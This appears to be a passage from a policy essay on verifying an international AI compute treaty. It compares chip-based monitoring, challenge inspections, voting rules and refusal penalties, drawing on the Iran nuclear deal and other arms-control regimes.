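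Iran's refusals in 2020 would have been an obvious test of the 24-day limit in section Q. The IAEA asked for access to Varamin and "Marivan" in January. Iran objected that the questions came from intelligence supplied by its enemies and concerned the distant past. In June the Board called on Iran to co-operate, and in late August the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reached an agreement in Tehran that gave inspectors access within weeks. The dispute lasted about seven months, nearly nine times the limit.

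By then the commission would have been a poor place to take the dispute, because Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018. That left the European members with four votes when they needed five. Iran would not have voted against itself, so they would have needed Russia or China. A fixed threshold becomes harder to reach each time a supporter leaves, and the negotiators had not provided for that.

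Defenders of the deal can argue that section Q worked without being used, because Iran knew it would lose a vote and so let inspectors in. While the United States was still a member, inspectors visited places under the protocol and the IAEA reported no refusals. That is some evidence for the argument, but the IAEA may have avoided requesting the most contentious visits. The 2020 refusals show little about how section Q would have worked with all eight members, because by then the United States had given up its vote and Iran had lost most of its economic benefits from the deal.

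### Access since the strikes

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and according to the IAEA, inspectors have made no visits under it since. They could still visit declared facilities. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. Inspectors' access to declared facilities lasted until the next day, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation.

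On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions over Iran's failure to keep its commitments. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on practical steps for resuming inspections in Cairo on 9 September, but the sanctions returned on 28 September, according to *Nuclear Agreement*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). By 19 November inspectors were back at many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit, Grossi told the Board (IAEA 2025). The next day the Board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

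Snapback worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not block it, but it did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. It could be used only once, so when the sanctions returned, the Europeans lost their strongest threat and Iran had one less reason to admit inspectors.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its work there. Inspectors returned in June to the Bushehr power plant, which is still the only facility they have been able to visit. The Board's decision in September to report Iran to the Security Council is unlikely to change this, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new measures in the Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

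Iran has made inspections part of a larger bargain. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would not see the damaged facilities until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

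Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would allow states to attack data centres as a last resort. Iran's case suggests that an attack can end inspections even at sites it did not hit. Before the first attack, the IAEA had verified nearly all of the 60% enriched uranium that it has since lost track of. That uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Supporters of the strikes could answer that Iran had already shut inspectors out of undeclared sites for four years, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants.

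In February 2026, three weeks before the second attack, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to check the stock as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", and inspectors never found out what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium remain at one site.

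## Chip-based monitoring and inspections: substitute or backstop

When satellites photographed vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, nobody abroad could find out whether they were moving uranium, because a drum of uranium keeps no record of where it goes. An AI chip is a computer, so engineers could build it to record its location and the computations it runs, and to send those records to another country. If that country could trust the records, it would have less need to send inspectors.

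### Records from the chip itself

Baker and colleagues' working paper explains how chip-based monitoring could work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which would log every job, including the code, the data and the resulting model. The chip would sign the log with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, so that A could check which chip produced the log and that nobody had altered it. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program without revealing their data to each other. A could use it to test B's model and learn only whether it had passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

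To enforce a limit on training, the chip also has to count operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 such mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters, but they are meant for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. One proposed design would instead spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each drawing down an allowance of computation. The blocks would have up to 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion in total.

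A chip can also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a question and times the signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius covers about 3,300 square kilometres, more than three times the largest search area under the nuclear test ban. Such a check could show that a chip registered in Malaysia was not in Shanghai, but not which building it was in.

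### Devices attached to the chips

Monitors could also fit separate devices, vetted by both sides, to chips already in use. One such device, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, and analysts check whether the sample fits the job the owner declared. The strongest taps would have to cover every link between chips, and manufacturers would need to redesign proprietary parts to make room for them. Taps also need the decryption key if the traffic is encrypted.

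Power sensors let a monitor estimate from a hall's electricity use how much computing it has done, subtract the declared jobs and ask what the rest was for. The monitor can also re-run random pieces of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

These methods work from outside the chip, so they have a margin of error. Suppose that sensors at a declared hall of 10,000 chips cannot account for 5% of its computing. That margin could conceal the work of 500 chips, which on the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

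11,691 ÷ 500 ≈ 23 days.

If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same concealed share would take more than six years to reach it. Attached sensors are therefore much more useful under a high training limit than under the draft's low one.

### How close the tools are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could, in under two years, design and test one promising device, a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. They expected it to fit existing chips. Two years have passed, and no such device appears to be in service. Limited funding may explain part of the delay. Baker and colleagues counted only $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, and found in early 2025 that hardly anyone was working on most of the problems they listed.

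Ansari repeats an estimate that counters built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If the leading chip firms started now, the counters would come into general use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the counters into every chip.

Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is only schematic. Two start-ups are working on other parts of the problem. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Lucid Computing is writing software to confirm whether a chip is training a model, and Amodo Design is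 developing ways to re-run jobs. The article notes that neither method can detect training in a hidden data centre.

Location checks are the furthest along of the chip-based monitoring methods. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where a chip is and whether it is genuine. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

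Few people claim that the tools could support a treaty yet. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, said in October that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped did not exist. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the data centres to switch back on.

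Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that are not ready, because inspectors can count chips and install cameras immediately. In the first years of an agreement, inspections would therefore substitute for chip-based monitoring, the reverse of the usual idea.

### The case for replacing visits

Once the tools work, the main argument for relying on them is that B would have no inspection to prepare for. B's staff can delete files within minutes of an inspection request, long before the 24 hours in the draft agreement run out. A tap or a signed log records a job as it runs, so B would have to falsify the record in real time and keep it consistent with the power readings.

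Monitoring can also reveal less than a visit. If each of 10,000 chips sends one yes-or-no answer a day, together they send about 1.25 kilobytes. At that rate, leaking a 2-terabyte model through rigged answers would take more than four million years. The protection is weaker for smaller secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes might be enough to give away an algorithm.

Some supporters would extend the idea to sites that nobody has found. They would build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. If B moved such chips to a warehouse and the licences ran out, the chips would be useless even if A didn't know the warehouse existed.

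But whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's computers. China has already objected to the idea. According to Free Times, it rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a few of B's own chips would issue the licences while A watched the traffic to and from them. A would see every licence but could not refuse one. This would suit a treaty between rivals better, although A could do no more than protest if it saw a licence that should not have been issued.

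### What still needs a visitor

Chip records are reliable only if the chip is on the register, genuine and untampered with. Past breaches of security hardware give reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. A government has far more resources and also has physical possession of the chips. Replacing older chips that lack good protection would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

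The table shows which methods are likely to catch each kind of cheating, assuming that the devices work as their designers intend.

| Cheating | Records from the chips | Taps and power sensors | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared cluster sends a false account of its work | likely | likely, if the hidden work exceeds the margin of error | unlikely on a short visit |
| Someone tampers with a chip or a device | only if the records stop or conflict | only if the records stop or conflict | likely, if they open the right server |
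| Registered chips move to a hidden site | likely, but without an address | show only that the chips have gone | a count reveals the gap; finding the chips takes a challenge inspection |
| The chips were never on the register | no | no | only a challenge inspection of the right building |

Inspectors are least able to detect a false account of what a declared facility is computing. If B trains a prohibited model in a declared hall but logs the work as answering customers' questions, visitors see the same racks they would see if the log were true, and B may switch off the screens under managed access. Network taps, sensors and re-running the logged work are better suited to detecting this.

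Tampering is the opposite case. If B's engineers extracted a chip's private key, another machine could sign answers as that chip, which would still seem to be in the hall after it had been removed. Ansari argues that monitors should settle for hardware that shows when somebody has broken into it, as the IAEA does, rather than demand hardware that nobody can break into. That standard requires people to inspect the hardware in person. Baker and colleagues likewise call for random inspections wherever the security features are not tamper-proof.

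Those would be routine inspections, and they could be small. If B had tampered with 5% of the 1,250 servers in its hall, a team that opened 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered server. But B could hide 62 altered servers much faster than a whole cluster. By the earlier labour figures, three to ten people could remove them in a day, so short notice matters even at declared sites.

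Diversion is already happening. The CSET article *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 halls like B's. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that on the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. The newspaper also cited a report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own.

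Nvidia, the company with the most control over the chips, is using software alongside its own inspections. It will keep visiting customers after delivery, and the software will help confirm chips' identities and locations when the US Commerce Department inspects a site, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

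Diverted chips can also be detected through the models trained on them. In November 2026 the American researcher Will Depue reported that six published models from four Chinese companies carried traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. Before training, developers fill a model with pseudorandom numbers, whose arrangement depends partly on the type of chip. Depue recovered 445 complete rows of these starting values in one DeepSeek model. His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The traces do not show where the chips were, so a company could have rented them legally abroad. The method also requires a copy of the model, and B would not publish a model it had trained in secret.

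For chips that were never registered, A still has to rely on its satellites, its engineer and a right to enter the warehouse. Violators could also combine hidden and monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects a violator to run forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster, then use the large monitored clusters for training, which needs far more computing. Inspectors at the warehouse would find a modest number of chips, while the finished model would have been trained in a declared hall. Comparing evidence from the two sites might reveal the plan, so challenge inspectors should be able to see the monitoring records from B's other sites.

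### Assurance and exposure

Monitoring devices, like inspectors, give a rival access that it could misuse. The United States, for example, eavesdropped during UNSCOM's inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that two rivals can make an agreement only if some level of access satisfies the state that is checking without endangering the state being checked.

More accurate location checks make diverted chips easier to find, but they also expose military sites. Scher and Thiergart count it as an advantage that a chip might reveal only its general location. A margin of 20 miles stops A from matching chips to a building and from drawing up a list of targets. If engineers improved the accuracy to 200 metres, A could find diverted chips more easily, but B would have revealed to A the position of every military data centre on the register.

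Daley's worry that solving one verification problem can make another worse applies to these devices too. Suppose B accepts a meter that reads a hall's power twice a second, and A then develops software that detects disguised training more reliably. Using the same readings, the software might also reveal how long B's training runs last and how often they fail. B would then have reason to demand a slower meter or a less detailed signal, which would hide the training rhythm again. A's government would be less certain than before, and its domestic critics could use the doubt to demand inspectors inside the hall.

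Negotiators could try to break this cycle by agreeing in advance on what information leaves the building. If both sides vet the program and it outputs only "pass" or "fail", A can learn little more by using better software. But Baker and colleagues point out that the more B knows about a test, the easier it is to cheat on it. Keeping the test secret brings back the same tradeoff, since it gives A more assurance but leaves B less sure of what it is giving away.

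B also has to worry that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side should scan the devices, take some apart and watch their manufacture. A permanent device may also expose more than a visit, even if it collects less at any moment. B might accept inspectors in a military data hall for three days, with the screens covered, but refuse a meter that ran there for ten years.

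### Alarms as triggers

Monitoring should reduce the number of visits A wants purely for reassurance. It also produces alarms, and every alarm that B cannot explain gives A a reason to ask for access. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give figures from simulated power data, but the hardware re-test described earlier shows that errors can be much more common on real chips.

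Even a low rate of error would swamp an inspectorate. Suppose B has declared 300 halls and monitors test each one once a day at a false alarm rate of 1%, the rate in Kimpson and colleagues' main results. The number of false alarms in a year would be

300 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 1,100.

If every alarm led to a challenge inspection, B would have used up the draft agreement's yearly quota of 20 within a week without breaking any rule. Staying within the quota would require the test to raise no more than about one false alarm per 5,500 readings.

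Requiring two different tests to agree would cut the false alarms to about 11 a year if their errors were independent. They may not be, because an unusual but lawful job could set off both tests. Requiring agreement would also make cheating easier, because a cheat would have to defeat only one test. If each test detected a disguised run on 87% of days, both would detect it on only 76% of days.

Most alarms need not lead to a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then investigating the site or staff more closely. After that, monitors could ask for more intrusive checks or, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster. Each step takes up B's time and reduces its secrecy, so an honest B has a reason to keep its records accurate. A guilty B would use the questions to stall, so its answers would need a deadline of hours, at least where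 the alarm suggests that chips are leaving a site.

An alarm, like a shortfall in B's chip inventory, lets A justify a request without exposing a source. A might therefore request inspections more often than members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have. But if A chose the sensitivity of the tests, it could set them to go off at the military halls it most wanted to see and use the alarms as a pretext. B could deliberately set off alarms with unusual but lawful computing jobs until the inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously or ran out of visits. The parties would have to set the thresholds jointly and count visits prompted by alarms separately from the 20, so that A kept its full quota for the warehouse.

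Negotiators could collect some of the missing figures before talks begin. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods that later AI agreements might need. Nvidia's software and site visits are one such test. If the company published how many of its 100,000 tracked chips stopped reporting or appeared in the wrong place each year, and how many of those its inspectors then found where they belonged, negotiators could estimate how many visits a larger system would need.

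## Notice, votes and refusals compared

Once an alarm, a satellite image or an engineer points A to the warehouse, the agreement's rules determine whether inspectors get in and how soon. The table compares the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues with six arms control regimes.

| Regime | Who asks | Evidence needed | Vote | Notice | Longest lawful delay | Perimeter | After a refusal | Times used |
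|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft (2025) | a party, or the Council itself | "credible information" | consensus of the Council | part of the 24 hours | 24 hours after the Council's call, no limit before it | undefined | no specific consequence | not in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | a member state | reasons, but no standard of proof | 31 of 41 can stop it | at least 12 hours before landing | 5 days at minimum notice | the accuser's, which the host may widen | breach, possible sanctions and UN referral | never |
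| INF Treaty quota visits (listed sites only) | either power | none | none | at least 16 hours before landing | 10 hours after inspectors name the site | agreed in advance | breach | regularly, 1988 to 2001 |
| Nuclear test ban | a party | monitoring data or lawful technical information | 30 of 51 must approve | up to nearly 6 days before landing | nearly 9 days | up to 1,000 km² | breach, possible UN referral | never, not in force |
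| UN inspections in Iraq | the inspectors | none | none | none | none | any site | Security Council, threat of force | often, 1991 to 1998 |
| IAEA special inspection | the IAEA | gaps in the state's information | none to ask, but the Board can add pressure | not set | unlimited | no rules | finding of breach, UN referral | once, by invitation |
| 2015 Iran deal | the IAEA | reasons for suspicion | 5 of 8, if talks fail | at least 24 hours | 24 days after the written request | not defined | UN sanctions could return | never to the last stage |

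### Which delays are short enough

None of these delays protects the files, which B can delete within minutes. Whether they protect the chips depends on how many people B can find. Suppose that 100 people are at work at all times in the hall of 10,000 chips, and that each server takes one to four person-hours, as estimated earlier. The last column below shows the smallest cluster that could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within each delay.

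| Rule | Delay | Share of the hall that B could clear | Smallest cluster that could finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 10 hours | 20% to 80% | 28,100 chips |
| AI draft | 24 hours | 48% to all of it | 11,700 chips |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 days | all of it | 2,300 chips |
| Nuclear test ban | 8.75 days | all of it | 1,300 chips |
| Iran deal | 24 days | all of it | 490 chips |

Only the INF Treaty's ten-hour limit would leave some servers in the hall under every labour estimate, and with 500 workers B could empty the hall even in that time. Under the AI draft's 24-hour limit, B could remove all the servers if each took less than about two person-hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips has only 125 servers, which the same 100 people could remove in 75 minutes to five hours. Any rule that allows time for inspectors to fly in is too slow for a cluster of that size.

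A higher training limit would change the last column but not the one before it. At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a cluster would need about 23,000 chips to finish a training run within the chemical convention's five days, but B could still empty the hall in that time.

### Freezing the site on notice

Negotiators could also require the host to freeze the site, letting nothing leave from the moment of the request. The INF Treaty had such a rule, which took effect an hour after inspectors named the site. In one hour, 100 workers could remove 2% to 8% of the servers in the large hall but 20% to 80% of the 1,000-chip cluster, so a freeze would help much less at the cluster.

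A freeze also makes violations easier to prove, because any lorry leaving the site is a breach, whatever it carries. Satellites might miss a departure, but inspectors already stationed in the country could watch the gate.

A freeze that began with the request would also cover the Council's deliberation, when the AI draft does not yet allow exit searches. It would reveal much less than a visit because nobody would have to enter the building. The parties might therefore let any one of them order a freeze without a vote. A freeze that lapsed after, say, 72 hours would put pressure on the Council to decide.

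If the warehouse really was a cold store, its owner would lose up to three days' deliveries, and someone would have to pay compensation. A hostile state could freeze one commercial site after another, so each freeze should count against an annual limit. A freeze order also reveals to B which building A suspects, and it cannot stop anyone inside from deleting files or sending the model out over a network. The host could also be required to preserve its data, but inspectors would have trouble showing what a wiped disk had contained.

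### Who can block whom

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 31 of the 41 council members must vote against an inspection to stop it. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, 22 of the 51 council members can stop one by staying away. Four of the eight members of the Iran deal's commission could block an inspection by denying it a majority, so Iran, Russia and China needed one European abstention. Under the AI draft, a single member can block an inspection.

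Past votes on Syria and Iran give a rough idea of how much the rule matters. In one, the OPCW's Executive Council called on Syria to put matters right after the organisation blamed it for sarin attacks. The motion won 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions, according to TRT World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to take action on Syria sarin attacks*. The table applies each rule to that vote and three others, scaling the thresholds to the size of the body.

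| Vote | For the Western position | Against | Others | Blocking vote of three quarters | Approval vote (30 of 51, or 5 of 8) | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA on Syria's reactor, 2011 | 17 | 6 | 12 | goes ahead | fails | fails |
| OPCW on the Shayrat visit, 2017 | 21 | 6 | 14 | goes ahead | fails | fails |
| OPCW on the sarin attacks | 29 | 3 | 9 | goes ahead | goes ahead | fails |
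| IAEA on Iran, 2026 | 23 | 3 | 9 | goes ahead | goes ahead | fails |

None of these votes concerned a challenge inspection, and some governments might vote differently if the result would send inspectors to an ally's facility. But opponents were far below the three quarters needed to block an inspection, and they would have fallen short each time even if every abstaining or absent member had joined them.

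The same margin also makes abusive requests hard to block. If Syria had demanded an inspection of an American base, the 29 members who voted against Syria over the sarin attacks would have been two short of the 31 needed to stop it. If the United States was among the 29, they would have been three short, because an accused state may not vote.

How much abuse to tolerate depends on how often requests are justified. Let g be the share of requests that concern a real violation, and suppose that missing a violation does k times as much harm as inspecting an innocent site. Letting every request through then does less harm than stopping every request if gk is greater than 1 − g, or

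g > 1 ÷ (1 + k).

If missing a violation is nine times as bad as holding an unjustified inspection, every request should go ahead as long as at least one in ten is justified. Voting on requests can improve on this only if members decide based on the evidence rather than on who is accused. Russia opposed the Western position in all four votes in the table, which suggests that alliances matter a great deal.

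Nobody knows how well the penalties for abusive requests in the chemical convention and the test ban would work, because no state has made a request under either treaty.

Under the chemical convention's rules, only a council of at least eight members could block a request by the United States or China to inspect the other. A council of seven would need six votes to block a request, but only the five neutral members could vote. On a council of eight, all six neutral members would have to agree to block it, and on a council of 12, nine of the ten would. A government worried about harassment might accept this rule if it trusted the neutral members, and might otherwise insist on a veto.

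### Spending a limited number of visits

A quota limits abuse without a vote, but the inspected state can count the visits and work out how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods. The inspected side sees each visit and can cheat in at most one period.

The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. Count an undetected violation as 1 for B, a detected one as −1 and no violation as 0. If A always inspected in the first period, B would cheat in the second, and the other way round, so A has to be unpredictable. Let q be the chance that A inspects in the first period. If B cheats then, it gains 1 − 2q on average. If it waits, it gains q, because it can cheat safely in the second period whenever A has already used its visit. A does best when B gains no more from one choice than from the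 other:

1 − 2q = q, so q = 1/3.

B's best reply is also to cheat in the first period a third of the time. B then cheats undetected in four ninths of cases, A catches B in one ninth, and B never cheats in the other four ninths.

A keeps its inspection in reserve two times out of three, and most of the deterrence comes from that reserve. In 1963 Dean likewise expected the United States to hold back the last of its two or three inspections. Under the AI draft's limit of 20 a year, A would have to save some visits for December. Otherwise, B could wait until A had made its last visit and then train until January. That would be ample time for a cluster of 1,000 chips, which needs 12 days. Letting unused visits carry over into the next year would make the end of the year matter less, though B would still know how many remained.

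B also chooses how much to cheat. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* models a single production site where more cheating brings a larger gain but makes an inspection more likely to detect it. For B, cheating more would mean putting more chips in the warehouse. A larger cluster finishes sooner, but it takes longer to clear and is easier for satellites to see.

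### How much a refusal proves

If B keeps the inspectors out, A has to decide how much more suspicious to be. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to suspected treaty violations. Let v be the chance of a violation before the request, s the chance that a violator refuses and t the chance that an innocent state refuses. After a refusal, the chance of a violation is

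vs ÷ (vs + (1 − v)t).

Suppose that A thought a violation 10% likely, and that 90% of violators and 30% of innocent states would refuse. The refusal then raises A's suspicion to

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%.

An innocent state might refuse because it has military or commercial secrets in the building. Managed access removes much of that reason. If it cut innocent refusals to 5%, a refusal would raise A's suspicion to

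0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045) = 67%.

The table adds other cases and shows A's suspicion after B agrees to the visit but before inspectors have seen anything. Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures only illustrate how the formula works.

| Case | Suspicion before | Violators who refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Suspicion after refusal | Suspicion after consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection for secrets | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
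| Managed access | 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Managed access with a long delay | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Hosts that nearly always refuse | 10% | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Managed access, cheating thought rare | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% | 0.2% |

In the third case, violators have had time to empty the building, so most of them can safely consent to an inspection. Refusal is then weaker evidence of a violation, and consent hardly reassures A. Slow access therefore weakens the evidence from B's answer as well as the evidence in the building.

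The fourth case resembles Iraq in the late 1990s. If a government would keep inspectors away from its leader's bodyguards whether or not it had banned weapons, inspectors learn very little from its refusal.

O'Neill also gave a rule for when to accuse. If F is the harm of a false accusation and M the harm of letting a violation pass, A should accuse when the chance of a violation exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. A refusal would justify an accusation if managed access were available, but not otherwise.

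The last row of the table illustrates O'Neill's main result, that a better verification system can leave more doubt. If B knows that A is likely to catch it, B is less likely to cheat. A then has more reason to attribute a suspicious sign to error or to B's ordinary secrecy. Here, better verification has cut the initial suspicion to 2%, so even a refusal under managed access leaves A thinking B is probably innocent. O'Neill sees this as an advantage because the doubt comes from successful deterrence. Politicians who demand unambiguous evidence may reject the better system because of that doubt.

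### Innocent states that refuse anyway

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models how refusals can lead to a mistaken attack. One country may or may not build a bomb, and its enemy has spies who are right more often than not. The country can prove its innocence by opening its facilities. Some governments would lose little by doing this, but others would find the humiliation worse than being attacked, and the enemy does not know which kind it faces.

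In some circumstances, every kind of government refuses inspection, and the enemy attacks even if its spies correctly report that the country has no bomb. Jelnov and colleagues also found that a country with less accurate intelligence is more eager to attack. Better spying deters the other side from building a bomb, so a refusal gives the enemy less reason for fear. The researchers cite Saddam Hussein as a leader who had something to lose from full compliance.

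A could make the same mistake if it treated B's refusal as the "credible evidence" that Article XII of the AI draft requires for an attack. If the chance of a violation were 25%, three out of four such attacks would hit an innocent site. Managed access reduces this danger, but not when a government would refuse inspection on any terms.

### Presuming a violation

Baker and colleagues take the presumption of violation from nuclear non-proliferation, and North Korea's case shows how it works. The IAEA's Board could send the case to the Security Council without proving that North Korea had diverted plutonium. North Korea had to remove the doubt, and because it refused the visit, the doubt remained.

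A presumption of this kind also gives innocent governments a stronger reason to accept managed access, since every refusal would lead to a referral. The refusals that remain are then better evidence of a violation. The effect is weaker for governments with little to fear from referral, such as the United States and China, which have vetoes.

Negotiators can also let verifiers request more information before an inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that arms control treaties often allow such requests, because satellite images may be ambiguous and intelligence documents may be fake. If B refuses to hand over its electricity records, A learns something before using up an inspection.

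### The American 60-day rule

The United States already punishes refusals without waiting for proof. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer of controlled goods to confirm that the goods are where they should be. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange these visits. A former US official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry sometimes allowed only half a day for a check.

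In October 2022 the export control agency of the US Commerce Department changed the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). If a host government persistently prevents checks, the agency can now treat the buyer as a security risk, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. A memorandum issued the same day set the timetable, as described in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*:

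1. If a check has not happened within 60 days of the request, the agency starts putting the buyer on the Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use exemptions from licensing for sales to that buyer, and need a signed statement from it for other sales.
2. If the host government still prevents the check 60 days after the listing, the agency starts putting the buyer on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence for whatever goods the entry specifies, and the government may refuse it.

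A committee of four or five government departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so the penalty is harder to lift than to impose.

The rule probably helped get some checks done. The law firm alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reported that the agency later took 27 more companies off the Unverified List after verifying them. But companies had also left the list before the timetable existed, including nine on the day the agency announced it, so the removals do not show how much the threat contributed.

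The company bears the penalty when its government refuses a visit, which is unfair to an innocent buyer but gives the company a reason to lobby for one. The timetable is also far too slow for AI, since a cluster of just 100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 120 days.

No published case appears to show the agency applying this timetable to a buyer of AI chips. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats silence as a warning sign immediately. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 rates about 16,000, so the limit is about

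12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. Either way, a data centre that refuses does not get the chips, or at least has to wait for them.

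### Settings that the AI proposals leave out

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues has the strictest access deadline of any regime except Iraq's and the INF Treaty's, but also the voting rule that makes inspections easiest to block. Daley's warning system leaves requests to a secretariat, and AI Frontiers' permanent auditors do not need requests.

None of the three appears to include a blocking vote, a freeze that starts with the request, or a deadline that also covers the council's deliberation. None appears to specify what other states may conclude from a refusal.

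Scher and colleagues do apply a kind of presumption to declared sites. Under Article VII, if the coalition's technical staff cannot get enough assurance about what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. Chip factories that the staff cannot monitor must also stop production. For the undeclared warehouse, the draft requires access within 24 hours but does not specify what happens if B misses that deadline. Article XI allows the Council to call for sanctions or make B give up hardware, but only after it has determined that a violation occurred, and B may have a seat on the Council.

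The draft's trade rules could provide an automatic penalty for refusing an inspection. Article VI sets a presumption that coalition members may buy AI chips from one another and outsiders may not. If a member that refused an inspection were treated as an outsider after, say, 48 hours, it would lose access to foreign chips without a vote and could regain it by opening the site. The United States would need a good reason to accept this, since its companies depend on chips made in Taiwan. China would lose less while it buys few Nvidia chips, so its suspension might also have to cover chipmaking equipment.
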